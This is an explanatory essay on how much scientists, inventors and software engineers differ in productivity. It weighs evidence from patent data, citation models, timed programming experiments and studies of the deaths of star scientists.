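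Patent records leave out inventions that companies keep secret, which they may do especially if competitors cannot work out how the inventions were made. Someone who improves a factory process every year may therefore seem less productive than a colleague who patented one minor product. Liu and colleagues found that inventors mattered more than firms across industries with different levels of secrecy, but their sample included only people with at least one patent.

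Patent records are a particularly poor measure of how much programmers differ. Programmers fix faults, speed up systems and write tools for colleagues, and little of this work leads to a patent. Companies can also protect code through copyright and secrecy instead of patenting it.

Companies also file patents for strategic reasons, such as blocking a competitor or gaining leverage in negotiations. They may protect one invention with several patents, including "continuations", which make further claims based on an earlier application. An inventor whose employer does this can have five patents for an idea that would have earned only one at another company. Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues left continuations out of their analysis, and Liu and colleagues got similar results when they did the same.

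The list of inventors can be misleading too. Under US law, only people who helped conceive an invention count as its inventors, but the patent office usually accepts the names on the application, so a laboratory head can appear on patents to which they contributed little. In Guccione and Roldan-Blanco's data, the highest total for one inventor in a single year was 709 patents, almost two a day, which probably reflects a team's work or a mistake in matching names. Such cases inflate the top of the distribution. Comparing people before and after they change companies does not remove these cases if a manager is named on a team's patents at both.

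## How much of the gap is ability, and how much is luck or resources?

A scientist with ten times the median number of citations may be more able than the median scientist, or may have had better luck, more money or an earlier start in building a reputation. The cause matters because a scientist brings the same ability to the next project but won't necessarily have the same luck or funding.

### Shockley's eight abilities

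Shockley explained a scientist's output as the product of eight abilities: finding a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write up, writing adequately, learning from criticism, submitting the paper to a journal, and persisting with any required changes. Someone 50% better than a colleague at all eight would publish about 26 times as many papers (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6) without being extraordinary at any of them.

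How rare such a person is depends on whether the eight abilities are correlated. Suppose that being 50% better than the median at any one ability puts someone at the 84th percentile for it. If people who are good at one ability are equally good at the rest, one person in six would be at least 26 times as productive as the median. If the abilities are unrelated, the log spread of productivity is ln 1.5 × √8, or about 1.15, and only about one person in 430 would reach that level. Real differences in ability could be smaller, since eight unrelated abilities would give a log spread of 1, like that of *Nature* authors, if someone at the 84th percentile for an ability were only 42% better at it than the median.

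In Shockley's laboratory data, publication rates were very unequal, and among people who published, the logarithms of those rates roughly followed a bell curve. This is what we would expect if output were the product of eight abilities, as he argued. But he counted papers and patents and measured none of the abilities, so the data could not show that they exist separately or that they multiply.

Clarence Zener's *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (1968) describes a typical laboratory distribution in which more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years, while a very small fraction wrote a major share of the papers. If productivity were a product of abilities, and therefore lognormal, it would never be zero. Such a product cannot explain the staff who published nothing unless some people entirely lack one of the abilities or chance plays a part.

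A lognormal curve can also arise without fixed differences in ability. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, attribute the curve to "proportionate differentiation", in which a person's output grows in proportion to what it already is. Two equally able scientists could then end up with very different outputs if one had a better start. The shape of the distribution therefore cannot show whether Shockley was right, and later researchers have looked at how careers unfold.

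### Luck in how many papers, and in which ones matter

Chance alone can explain why some Zener employees published nothing. If every employee were equally productive and averaged 1.1 papers in four years, with papers arriving at random, a third of them would publish nothing. But only about one in 180 would publish five or more, and they would write less than 3% of the papers. Chance alone can't explain the top of the distribution, where a few people wrote a far larger share.

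John Huber's *A New Model That Generates Lotka's Law* (2002) combines chance with lasting differences between people. Each person in the model has a constant average rate of output, but the papers or patents arrive at random, so two people with the same rate can have quite different records. Rates and career lengths vary from person to person. Huber's simulations matched three real samples with errors of 7% or less. Earlier success doesn't raise anyone's rate in the model, so a skewed distribution like Lotka's can arise without that effect.

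Luck also affects how much attention each paper gets. For *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues reconstructed thousands of scientific careers and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn did his Nobel-winning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire.

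The researchers then asked whether luck was enough. In their random model, every paper by every scientist draws its impact from the same distribution, and scientists differ only in how many papers they write. This model gave the wrong relationship between the number of papers and the impact of the best one. It also could not explain why the authors of very highly cited papers tended to have well-cited work in general. Sinatra and colleagues therefore added a personal factor:

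citations to a paper = Q × p

Here Q is constant for each scientist, and p is luck, drawn anew for each paper from the same distribution for every scientist. Both are roughly lognormal. The variance of the logarithm was 0.21 for Q and 0.93 for p, so luck accounted for about 82% of the variation between papers. A scientist at the 99th percentile of Q gets 2.9 times as many citations for a paper as a median scientist with the same luck. A paper at the 99th percentile of luck gets 9.4 times as many citations as a paper by the same scientist with median luck.

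Over a whole career, luck matters much less, as it does for inventors with many patents. The median scientist in the fitted model wrote about 28 papers, and at that length luck accounts for only about 7% of the variation in total citations. Most of the rest comes from the number of papers and, to a lesser extent, Q, which are only weakly related. For a career's single best paper, luck and Q matter about equally, so shortlisting scientists by their most famous result is a much noisier way to find high-Q people than looking at everything they have written.

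A later analysis, *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019), found a smaller role for luck. It applied the same model to 1.2 million scientists and to people who make films, music and books. Luck's share of the variation between works was 52% in theoretical computer science and 56% in space science and astronomy, compared with the 82% implied by the 2016 figures. The two studies cover different groups. The main 2016 sample had publication records of at least 20 years, and a group that includes a wider range of scientists will tend to have a wider spread of Q.

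Q captures more than ability. It includes anything that raises a scientist's citations throughout a career, which may include a famous university, a fashionable topic or prejudice about gender. Q may also change over time. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) modifies the model so that a person's Q rises for a limited period. Someone who hires a scientist during such a streak would overestimate the scientist's later work.

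### Advantage that builds on itself

Sociologists call the tendency of success to bring more success cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect, after a passage in the Gospel of Matthew. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours points out in *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) that citations could be heavy-tailed even if scientific ability is not, for example if everyone cites the paper that already has the most citations.

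In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, Simkin (2021) simulated the citations of 1,000 equally able scientists with 25 papers each. He and a colleague had earlier inferred from identical misprints in reference lists that authors copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. In the simulations, authors are more likely to copy a citation if the cited scientist already has many citations, and a tenth of citations are self-citations. In more than half of the simulations, at least one scientist wrote three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If those 25 papers were assigned to scientists at random, the probability would be about 0.2%.

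Simkin also argues that Sinatra and colleagues miscalculated their random model's prediction. When he calculated it his way for his simulated data, the model with Q still fitted better, but by much less. His model therefore generates data that look as if scientists differ in talent, even though the simulated scientists do not.

Simkin's other evidence is mixed. Authors have cited one nonexistent paper about 400 times because they forgot to delete it from a publisher's template, where it was a sample reference. Only 6 of 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, are on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists. But fewer than 1% of mathematicians are on it, so Abel winners are about 29 times as likely to be listed as mathematicians in general. So citations are a poor guide to who the best mathematicians are, but they are far from random.

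Simkin's simulated scientists publish all their papers at the start, so the model cannot be used to test whether a hit brings more citations to later papers. If reputation were very powerful, the papers a scientist published after their most-cited one should average more citations than those published before it. Sinatra and colleagues found no discernible difference between the two groups. This is evidence against a strong Matthew effect in citations, though it does not rule out an advantage gained before publishing anything, such as a place in a leading laboratory.

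Azoulay, Stuart and Wang tested the effect of status more directly in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014). They studied biomedical scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American funder, had appointed as investigators, a prestigious post with generous funding. Because the money could improve a scientist's later work, they looked only at papers published before the appointment and compared them with closely matched papers by other scientists. The quality of those papers could not have changed, so any extra citations would have to come from the scientists' new status. Citations rose, but only a little and for a short time. The rise was larger when a paper's quality was uncertain and when the scientist had been less eminent before the appointment.

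Publishing might become easier with success. Petersen and colleagues examined the intervals between an author's successive papers in the same leading journal and concluded that the Matthew effect operates on individual authors. But average intervals can shrink even if nobody speeds up, as in a model like Huber's, where the authors who reach a tenth paper are mostly those who were fast from the start.

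### Money, time and assistants

Resources may matter more than fame. *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (Zhang and co-authors, 2022) combined data on the jobs and publications of 78,802 tenure-track academics at 262 American universities with federal survey data. It found that academics at prestigious universities published more mainly because they had more funded doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The advantage was concentrated in disciplines where research groups usually publish together. Academics at more prestigious universities did not write many more papers without their group members, and individual group members did not publish much more either.

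An ordinary professor who took over such a post and its students might therefore produce much of what the previous holder did. But Zhang and co-authors studied why some universities outperform others, not why professors in the same department differ.

In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) tried to estimate how productive individual professors would be if they all had the same time and funding. Ordinary methods do not work well for this, because nobody can count units of knowledge and an hour of a professor's research time has no market price. So they asked professors what they would give up for more time and for more funding.

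Suppose one more unit of material lets a factory owner make α more products, each of which sells for a price p. The owner should pay up to p × α for the material, so anyone who knows p and the most the owner will pay can work out α without seeing the factory's output. Similarly, the more a professor believes she could do with another $250,000, the larger the pay cut she should accept to get it.

The survey asked professors to imagine four changes to their jobs over the next five years: $250,000 more in guaranteed research funding, $1 million more, no administrative duties, or 20 more hours of duties a month. For each, they gave the lowest salary at which they would accept. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for each extra dollar of funding and $68 to avoid an hour of administration. The economists used these answers to fit a model in which

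scientific output = α × funding^γ × research time^(1−γ)

The exponent γ measures how much a professor's work depends on funding, and it was highest in chemistry and engineering. The multiplier α is the professor's productivity after accounting for funding and time. The model also includes each professor's preferences for salary, leisure and scientific output, because a professor may want funding for reasons other than being good at using it.

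Within broad fields, researchers at the 90th percentile were about 52 times as productive as those at the 10th. After the economists controlled for differences such as rank, background and type of research, the ratio was about 29. The gap between top researchers and the median is smaller. If productivity is lognormal, the 90th percentile is about 5.4 times the median (the square root of 29), and the 99th percentile is about 21 times the median.

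At the top, productivity followed a power law with an exponent of roughly 2 to 3, whether the economists looked at the top 20% or the top 1%. This means that between an eighth and a quarter of the people above a given level of productivity in that range are also above twice that level. The 99.9th percentile would then be 2.2 to 3.2 times the 99th. A lognormal distribution with the same ratio of 29 between the 90th and 10th percentiles gives 2.7, so using a power law instead makes little difference up to the 99.9th percentile.

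Allowing for time and funding did little to narrow the spread. In the same sample, the 90-to-10 ratio for field-adjusted citations was 56. The economists estimate that differences in productivity account for 46% of the variance in the logarithm of output, or 80% if they ignore how productivity and inputs vary together. The lower figure is puzzling because they also report that more productive professors get more funding and time, so counting that overlap towards productivity should raise its share.

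The economists call their results plausible upper bounds, and there are several reasons to treat 29 as a ceiling. The estimates measure professors' beliefs about themselves, so overconfidence in some and modesty in others would widen the spread. The offers were hypothetical, and only 3.3% of the professors invited completed the survey, although respondents' publications and grants resembled those of the other invitees. Still, professors with higher estimated productivity published more and received more citations, so the estimates reflect more than overconfidence.

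A single multiplier also leaves out differences in how people work. A professor who depends on expensive equipment may outproduce a theorist when both have $1 million and fall behind when both have $10,000, so no one ratio between them holds at every level of funding. The economists cannot tell whether a high α comes from fixed ability or from advantages built up over a career, such as good collaborators, data and methods. The same is true of inventor effects.

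### Does past output predict future output?

Daniel and Todd distinguish between differences visible afterwards (ex post) and those predictable in advance (ex ante). The startup founders in their data ended up with extremely unequal wealth, but an investor meeting them on their first day might have had little idea who would succeed. If so, the founders' expected outcomes would vary much less than their actual outcomes, which have a very heavy tail. An employer deciding whom to hire needs to know candidates' expected outcomes, which past records only partly reveal.

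Kwiek and Roszka (2023), in *Once highly productive, forever highly productive?*, followed the careers of 2,326 Polish full professors in science, technology, mathematics and medicine. They ranked the professors by output at each career stage, giving more weight to articles in more prestigious journals. About half of those in the most productive fifth as assistant professors were still in the top fifth as associate professors, and about half of the top associate professors were still there as full professors. If past output did not predict later output, only 20% would have stayed at the top. Very few moved between the top and bottom fifths.

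Suppose the logarithm of researchers' output follows a bell curve at each stage. If half of those in the top fifth at one stage are still there at the next, the correlation between the two stages is about 0.6. Suppose also that log output is the sum of a lasting part, which is the same at both stages, and a passing part, which is independent each time. The correlation then equals the lasting part's share of the variance, which would be about 60%.

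Some of that 60% comes from lasting advantages other than ability, such as keeping the same laboratory and collaborators. The study also covers only people who eventually became full professors. Including those who left academia or were never promoted might well raise the correlation, since many of them would have been unproductive throughout.

### From a tenfold record to a lasting difference

When a record is partly luck, the people with the best records have usually had better luck than average, so their later output tends to fall back towards the average even if their ability stays the same. This is called regression to the mean.

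Suppose that half the variance in log output is lasting and half is passing, and that both parts follow a bell curve. Ruth has produced ten times as much as Sam over the past five years. On a logarithmic scale the gap between them is ln 10, or 2.30. On average, half of any gap in log output is lasting, so the expected lasting gap is 1.15. Undoing the logarithm gives

exp(0.5 × ln 10) = √10 ≈ 3.2

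Ruth is probably about three times as productive as Sam, and the best forecast is that she will produce about three times as much over the next five years. Luck probably accounts for part of Ruth's good record and part of Sam's poor one.

A longer record gives a more reliable answer. If Ruth's tenfold lead were instead her average lead (on the logarithmic scale) over four five-year periods, with luck independent from one period to the next, the lasting part would make up 80% of the variance, and the expected lasting gap would be 6.3-fold.

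The most able researchers are further above the median in ability than the researchers with the best records are likely to be. If log output has a standard deviation of 1 and half its variance is lasting, the lasting part has a standard deviation of √0.5, or 0.71. A researcher at the 99th percentile of lasting productivity is then exp(0.71 × 2.33), or 5.2, times as productive as the median. A researcher at the 99th percentile of recorded output has produced ten times as much as the median, but their expected lasting productivity is only 3.2 times the median, because many people with top records were lucky rather than among the best.

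| Share of variance that is lasting | Expected lasting gap behind a tenfold difference in output | 99th percentile of lasting productivity ÷ median, if σ = 1 for output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| 80% | 6.3 | 8.0 |

The 20% row is close to what Sinatra and colleagues found for single papers, and the 60% row is close to the persistence among Polish professors. Both columns still include the effect of any lasting resources. If three fifths of the lasting variance in Ruth and Sam's field came from the researchers themselves, and the rest came from unrelated differences between their laboratories, a tenfold difference in output over five years would imply an expected personal gap of about twofold.

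## Are some software engineers ten times as productive as others?

Programmers are easier to compare fairly than scientists or inventors, because researchers can give several programmers the same task and time them. The idea of the "10x programmer" goes back to a 1960s experiment of this kind.

### The 28-to-1 figure

In 1966 three researchers at the System Development Corporation in California wanted to know whether programmers would debug faster at a terminal connected directly to the computer than by handing in a job and waiting for the computer to run it. Their paper, *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968), reported that debugging was faster at the terminal, but the researchers were more impressed by the differences between programmers.

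*The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) describes the experiment, in which twelve experienced professionals each wrote and debugged two programs. One program, Algebra, evaluated algebraic expressions, and the other, Maze, found the only path through a 20-by-20 maze. For the first program, six people debugged at a terminal and six waited two hours for each set of results. The groups swapped conditions for the second.

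The ratio of 28 to 1 compares the slowest person, who needed 170 hours to debug Algebra, with the fastest, who needed 6. In 1981 Thomas Dickey pointed out that these two people had not been doing the same job. According to Guzdial's *Is There a 10x Gap Between Best and Average Programmers?*, the slow programmer wrote in machine language, which spells out every step for the processor, and had to wait for results, while the fast one used a high-level language at a terminal.

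Prechelt found that the largest ratio among people who worked under the same conditions was 14 to 1, or 9.5 to 1 without the three of the twelve who had used a low-level language. Dickey attributed only 5 to 1 to the programmers themselves. Jørgensen (2023), in *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, got about 4 to 1 from the same experiment. He averaged over groups of four or five people who had the same task and tools, whereas Prechelt reported the ratio for the most uneven group.

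The uncorrected figure spread anyway. According to Shape of Code, a blog about software research, the first paper appeared in an obscure journal in 1967, with a critique stressing how uncertain the measurements were. The 1968 paper appeared in a widely read journal and gave a table of ratios without the raw data needed to check them. Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month*, a classic book on managing software projects, put the average ratio between the best and worst of these programmers at about 10 to 1, as quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The "10x engineer"*.

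Many people now say that the best programmers are ten times as productive as the *average* one, which is a much bigger claim than saying they are ten times as productive as the worst. If the ratio of best to median speed equals the ratio of median to worst, a best programmer who is ten times as fast as the worst is only about 3.2 times (√10) as fast as the median.

### Comparing quarters instead of extremes

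Because the best-to-worst ratio grows with group size, Prechelt proposed splitting each group into quarters by speed and comparing the median of the slowest quarter with the median of the fastest. One person who gets hopelessly stuck then has little effect on the result if the group has at least nine members.

He also wanted a sample larger than twelve programmers, so he collected 1,491 work times from 614 people on 61 tasks, which included writing programs, modifying them, finding faults and answering questions about code. The slowest quarter typically took two to three times as long as the fastest quarter, and rarely more than four times. The slower half usually took about twice as long as the faster half, though the ratio was higher for writing programs from scratch.

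If working times are lognormal, these ratios imply that a programmer at the 99th percentile of speed is two to three times as fast as the median. The gap in industry may be larger, because most of Prechelt's participants were computer science students with similar training. In many of the experiments, people could also finish sooner by handing in worse work.

Prechelt later asked programmers to solve one problem in a language of their choice. Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes*, which uses the results as a teaching exercise, reports times from 0.6 to 63 hours, a ratio of 105 to 1. Among those who chose Java, the ratio was 17 to 1. The 75th percentile time was 2.55 times the 25th, and the 90th was 3.7 times the median.

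Third Bit concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones, but the 3.7 ratio does not show this. It means that a slow programmer, at the 90th percentile of hours, took 3.7 times as long as the median one. The gap between the median and a fast programmer could be smaller.

### How much one programmer varies

These figures don't distinguish a fast programmer from one who had a good day. That requires timing the same people on several tasks, as Nichols (2020) did in *The End of the Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity*. He used records from a course that he and his colleagues taught at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, covering the 494 students, mostly working professionals, who had completed all ten assignments in the programming language C. Each assignment was a small program that had to pass a fixed set of tests, and Nichols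 compared each student's time with the group's average for that assignment. Nexus Decode's *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020) reproduces his account of the results.

Nichols compared how long 494 students took to complete ten assignments. On a single assignment, the slowest student took up to 55 times as long as the fastest. Over all ten, the ratio was about 17, and half of the students were within a factor of two of one another. Of the 494 students, 482 were faster than average at least once, and 415 were slower than average at least once. A student's best and worst rankings were 249 places apart on average. Nichols could confidently say only that the top 5% of students belonged somewhere in the top 20%.

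Nichols attributed about half of the variation in time to differences between students and the other half to differences between one student's own assignments. Jørgensen reanalysed the same data and put this within-student share at 37%. His figure may be lower because he used the logarithm of productivity, which gives less weight to the occasional assignment that took someone extremely long. Among 20 Norwegian professionals who each made the same five changes to a web system, the within-person share was 36%.

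That share isn't all luck, since a student who knows statistics well may be fast on a statistical program and ordinary on other programs. An employer who always gave that student statistical work would get a lasting benefit.

Jørgensen reports that the lasting variance between people, on a log scale, was 0.22 for Nichols's students and 0.13 for the Norwegians. The log spread σ is the square root of this variance, which is 0.47 for the students and 0.36 for the Norwegians.

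| Group | σ on one task | 99th percentile ÷ median on one task | Lasting σ | Lasting 99th ÷ median | Lasting 99.9th ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nichols's 494 students | 0.59 | 4.0 | 0.47 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Jørgensen's 20 Norwegian professionals | 0.45 | 2.8 | 0.36 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

These modest spreads are enough to produce the large ratios. Among 494 people with a σ of 0.59, the slowest would typically take about 36 times as long as the fastest on one task. Over ten tasks, good and bad days would mostly cancel out and the ratio would be about 19, close to the 17 that Nichols observed. But only about one person in two million would be ten times as fast as the median over the long run. That estimate assumes the lognormal curve holds that far out, and a sample of 494 is too small to test this.

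### The shape of the distribution

Jørgensen added two more groups: 100 developers from Eastern European outsourcing companies and 16 developers who each built the same small web application, which took 41 hours on average. The four groups worked on 21 tasks in total. The researchers sent inadequate solutions back for more work or excluded them.

The paper defines productivity as one divided by the time taken. The more productive half of each group was on average 2.44 times as productive as the other half. The paper gives two different averages for the ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles, but its figures for the individual tasks average about 3.6. That would put the 90th percentile at about 1.9 times the median. A lognormal distribution was the best fit for ten of the tasks, a power law that drops off faster at the top was the best fit for another ten, and a pure power law was the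 best fit for only one.

That task was the hardest for the Eastern European group, and only 15 of the 100 developers solved it acceptably. Among those 15, the 90th percentile was just 1.26 times as productive as the 10th, the smallest gap for any task. This ratio compares working times, so it leaves out the 85 who failed, even though their failure would matter far more to someone choosing a developer for that task.

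Jørgensen also explains why Nichols could say that a few very slow people cause most of the differences, while Jørgensen himself stresses the very fast ones. Suppose three programmers need 20, 40 and 80 hours for the same job. The slow one takes 40 hours longer than the median one, while the fast one saves only 20. But if each works 1,600 hours a year on such jobs, they finish 80, 40 and 20 of them. The fast one finishes 40 more than the median one, while the slow one finishes only 20 fewer. So avoiding slow programmers matters more to a company that needs one job done, while finding fast ones matters more to a company hiring permanent staff.

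Experience made little difference. Among Nichols's students, those with more than ten years of experience were about 20% less productive than average. The gaps between programmers were also no larger among experienced people than among beginners, which Jørgensen takes as evidence against cumulative advantage. This evidence is limited, because he compared different people at different stages instead of following the same people over time. For example, some of the best programmers may have moved into management.

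Workplace records show much larger gaps. Jørgensen cites a 2012 study by Bryan of almost 200 programmers who worked on the same application at one company over 12 years. The most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks, and one person completed 8.3%, about 16 times the average. With a σ of 0.47, the top quarter would complete only about 42%. A share of 77% would need a σ of about 1.4, similar to that of US inventors' patent counts. As with patents, differences in time worked probably explain part of the gap, because not everyone worked on the system full time. A one-line fix also counts the same as a month's work.

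### McConnell and Bossavit

The best-known defender of the tenfold claim is Steve McConnell, author of the programming manual *Code Complete* and head of the training company Construx. His 2008 Construx post, *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development*, argues that the 1968 data, even after allowing for their flaws, show more than a tenfold difference between the best and worst programmers. He cites eight later publications as confirmation.

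Laurent Bossavit, a French software consultant, looked up the citations and, in *Fact and folklore in software engineering* (2010), accused McConnell of using them to make an unsupported opinion look scientific. He did not deny that differences of that size might exist, but argued that nobody had demonstrated them. He has since withdrawn the article in favour of his book, *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*. According to Guzdial, he objects there that some of the studies measured time and others lines of code, and that nobody had replicated any of the results.

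McConnell replied citation by citation in *Origins of 10X*. Curtis concluded from a 1981 study of 60 programmers that claims of "order of magnitude" differences seemed justified. DeMarco and Lister gave 166 professionals the same assignment at their own workplaces in 1985, and the best were 5.6 times as fast as the worst who finished. About 10% never finished, so McConnell called the full ratio "essentially infinite". In Card's 1987 figures, productivity varied by 8.8 to 1 on large projects and 21.6 to 1 on small ones.

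McConnell is right that several groups of professionals have shown gaps of around ten to one between best and worst, and that people who never finish should be counted. The experiments by Nichols and Jørgensen also show that lasting differences exist, so Bossavit's word "folklore" is too strong if it includes those differences.

But only three of the eight citations provide separate sets of measurements of individuals. By McConnell's account, one of the others (Valett and McGarry) uses the same data as Card. Another summarises earlier studies and includes a 28-to-1 figure, which is presumably the 1968 result. Two are about a model for estimating the cost of software projects, in which strong and weak *teams* differ by a factor of four or five. The fifth contains experience reports.

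These measurements do not support a tenfold gap between the best programmers and ordinary ones. If about 150 people finished DeMarco and Lister's assignment, a best-to-worst ratio of 5.6 implies a σ of about 0.3, and a programmer at the 99th percentile would be about twice as fast as the median. Even Card's ratio of 21.6, if it came from a group of that size, implies a σ of about 0.6, and the 99th percentile would be about four times the median.

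McConnell also said he had seen no study contradicting the tenfold claim. By then, Prechelt's report, which puts the typical gap between the slower and faster halves of programmers at about two to one, was more than ten years old. The two findings are compatible because the tenfold figure compares the extremes rather than the halves, but a manager probably won't find tenfold differences in a team of eight.

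### Choosing what to build

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what the program should do and supplied the tests it had to pass, so the results show how fast people write a program to someone else's specification. ACCU (2020), a programmers' association, notes that a programmer can work faster than anyone else and still have zero productivity if the client has no use for the programs. Bossavit describes the opposite case, a programmer who seems slow because she is thinking of an idea that will save her team from building several complex features.

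Even when the task is fixed, working time doesn't measure the quality of the result. According to McConnell, the programs in the 1968 study differed by 10 to 1 in running speed and 5 to 1 in size. Prechelt found that people differed little in how long they took to review code for defects. Reviewers can stop at almost any time, and Prechelt thought the better ones probably found more defects instead of finishing sooner.

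Counting lines of code doesn't settle how productive programmers are, because it doesn't measure how useful their software is. McConnell compares two spreadsheet programs from around 1990. Microsoft's team spent 50 staff-years on the 649,000 lines of Excel 3.0, while Lotus spent 260 staff-years on the 400,000 lines of version 3 of 1-2-3. In lines per staff-year, Microsoft's team was more than eight times as productive. But if the two products were equally useful, the extra lines were no advantage, and Microsoft's team was only 5.2 times as productive.

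Programmers also choose how to solve a problem, and this choice can matter more than how fast they type. Jørgensen describes an earlier study in which one developer delivered a good web application in less than a week, while others took weeks or months on the same project. He suggests that this may happen when an already productive developer finds a very clever solution. It is hard to predict who will find one, and someone who does so once may not do it again.

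Alan Eustace, then a vice president at Google, gave the company's 300-fold figure, which refers to value. Guzdial quotes him as saying that he would rather lose a whole year's intake of engineering graduates than one exceptional engineer, and that a single person had started Gmail. But Eustace chose Gmail as an example after it had succeeded. Other engineers may have started equally promising products that failed.

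Suppose that an engineer's contribution is their speed multiplied by the value of the projects they choose, and that the two are independent. For speed, take the lasting σ of 0.47 from Nichols's students. For choice of project, assume a σ of 1. Nobody has measured it, but this is about the spread of career output among authors in *Nature*. The variances add, so the combined σ is √(0.22 + 1), or about 1.1, and an engineer at the 99th percentile would contribute 13 times as much as the median. In this example 10x engineers are fairly common. Speed accounts for less than a fifth of the variance, so most of their lead comes from choosing projects well, a skill like research taste that timed programming tasks do not test.

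## What happens to colleagues and fields when a star scientist dies?

The comparisons so far count only each researcher's own output. A top scientist may also affect what others produce, for example by giving colleagues ideas and criticism, or by discouraging rivals from entering the field. Economists call such effects spillovers.

Spillovers are hard to measure because star scientists choose whom they work with. If a star's collaborators publish a lot, the star may have made them productive or may have picked productive people. Comparing collaborators before and after a partnership ends has a similar problem, since partnerships often end because someone has run out of ideas or lost interest in the subject. But when a scientist dies unexpectedly, the partnership ends for a reason unrelated to how the survivor's work was going. Economists therefore treat such deaths as natural experiments,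 events that separate people almost at random. Expulsions and mass emigration also separate scientists, but they remove many people at once.

### How economists matched the survivors

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang started with 10,349 elite American life scientists, about 5% of the profession. Each met at least one of seven criteria, such as being among the most cited or best funded, belonging to the National Academy of Sciences or winning a leading prize for young researchers. Of these stars, 248 died between 1979 and 2003 aged 67 or younger and still active in research. The economists used obituaries to find the causes of death and kept only the 112 who had died suddenly. These 112 had, on average, published 140 papers and died at 57.

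The economists then identified the stars' co-authors at American medical schools, 5,267 people, or 47 per star. Few were close partners. At least half had written only one paper with the star, and the last joint paper had appeared, on average, nine years before the star's death.

The survivors' output would have changed even if the star had lived, because scientists publish more at some ages than at others and journals publish more papers every year. So the economists looked for a match for each survivor among scientists who had worked with a star who did not die. They sorted scientists into about 51,000 groups by year of degree, number of papers written with the star, time since the last of these, papers published in the year of the death, papers published before then, and the star's citations. Each match had to come from the survivor's own group, and they found one for 96% of survivors.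 The groups had to be fairly broad, because splitting each in two by one more trait would have left about 30% of survivors without a match.

The estimate compares the change in survivors' output with the change in their counterparts' output, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose that survivors scored 20 points a year for their papers before the death and 19 afterwards, while their counterparts went from 20 to 21. Without the death, the survivors would presumably have reached 21, so the death lowered their score by 2 points out of 21, or about 10%. The method works only if the two groups would have followed the same path without the deaths. Their output had moved together before the deaths, and the economists found no effect when they gave the counterparts' stars invented dates of death.

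### What the collaborators lost

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang weighted each paper by its journal's impact factor, which measures how often other papers cite the journal's average article. After a star died, collaborators' weighted output fell by 8.2%. Part of this fall came from losing joint papers with the star, but their output without the star also fell, by 5.3%. The effect grew over time and became statistically significant after three or four years. The economists found no sign of recovery in the 15 years they followed, which makes grief an unlikely explanation. They suggest that the loss took time to appear because collaborators were still using the star's last ideas and spending grants that run for three to five years.

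The table gives the change in output for particular groups of collaborators, calculated from the estimates by Azoulay and colleagues.

| Group of collaborators | Change for this group | Change for the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| The quarter whose topics overlapped most with the star's | −17% | −6% (all others) |
| Those whose star was in the most-cited quarter of stars | −11% | −3% (all others) |
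| Those with ten or more joint papers | −10% | −7% (one or two joint papers) |
| Those at the same institution as the star | −5% | −9% (all others) |
| Former students and postdoctoral researchers of the star | −3% | −8% (all others) |
| Those always in the middle of the author list with the star | +1% | −9% (all others) |

Only the difference for overlapping topics is statistically significant at the 5% level. The differences for the most-cited stars and for middle authors are significant only at the 10% level, and the rest could easily be chance. In the life sciences, the first author usually does most of the work and the last author heads the laboratory, so two coauthors who are always in the middle of the author list may hardly know each other.

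Azoulay and colleagues conclude that collaborators mainly lost a source of ideas. Collaborators of well-funded stars and of stars with ties to funding committees did not lose more than others, as would be expected if stars had mattered because they gave people access to money. But the researchers could not test some kinds of access, such as influence over journal editors. The small loss at the star's own institution is also hard to interpret, because the institution may have compensated the star's colleagues.

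Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, examined how survivors' expertise affected their losses. They searched for life scientists with more than 50 papers whose annual output had dropped within two years from over 20 papers to fewer than three. They checked obituaries and other records for 102 candidates and found that 63 had died unexpectedly. They then measured how far each star's expertise was from each co-author's, using the journals where the two had published separately. Two scientists are close if their journals cite the same literature.

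Compared with co-authors at a middle distance, the closest 40% lost 18% of their impact-weighted output and 11% of their papers. The most distant 15% lost about 13% of their papers, but their impact-weighted output did not fall significantly. Si and Wang suggest that close co-authors lose a source of ideas, which reduces their best work most, while distant co-authors lose a skill that is hard to replace, as when a cancer specialist loses the statistician who designed her trials.

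The result for close co-authors agrees with the earlier finding on overlapping topics, but the result for distant ones is less certain. Si and Wang chose the boundaries between the groups after looking at the data, although other boundaries gave similar results. A formal test also did not confirm that losses were largest at both extremes (p = 0.16). Their comparison includes only people who lost a star, so it is better for comparing losses between groups than for measuring the overall loss.

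### The loss in collaborators' worth of output

If a star's 47 collaborators each lose 8.2% of their output, as the 2008 figures suggest, together they lose as much as 3.9 average collaborators produce. Not counting papers written with the star, each loses 5.3%, for a total of 2.5 collaborators' output. Given the margin of error in the 5.3%, this second total could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.5.

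Si and Wang's estimates imply a similar total. Co-authors' paper counts fell by about 3%, averaged over the three groups. Si and Wang did not limit co-authors to American medical schools, so they counted 147 per star. The loss per star is therefore about four co-authors' worth of papers.

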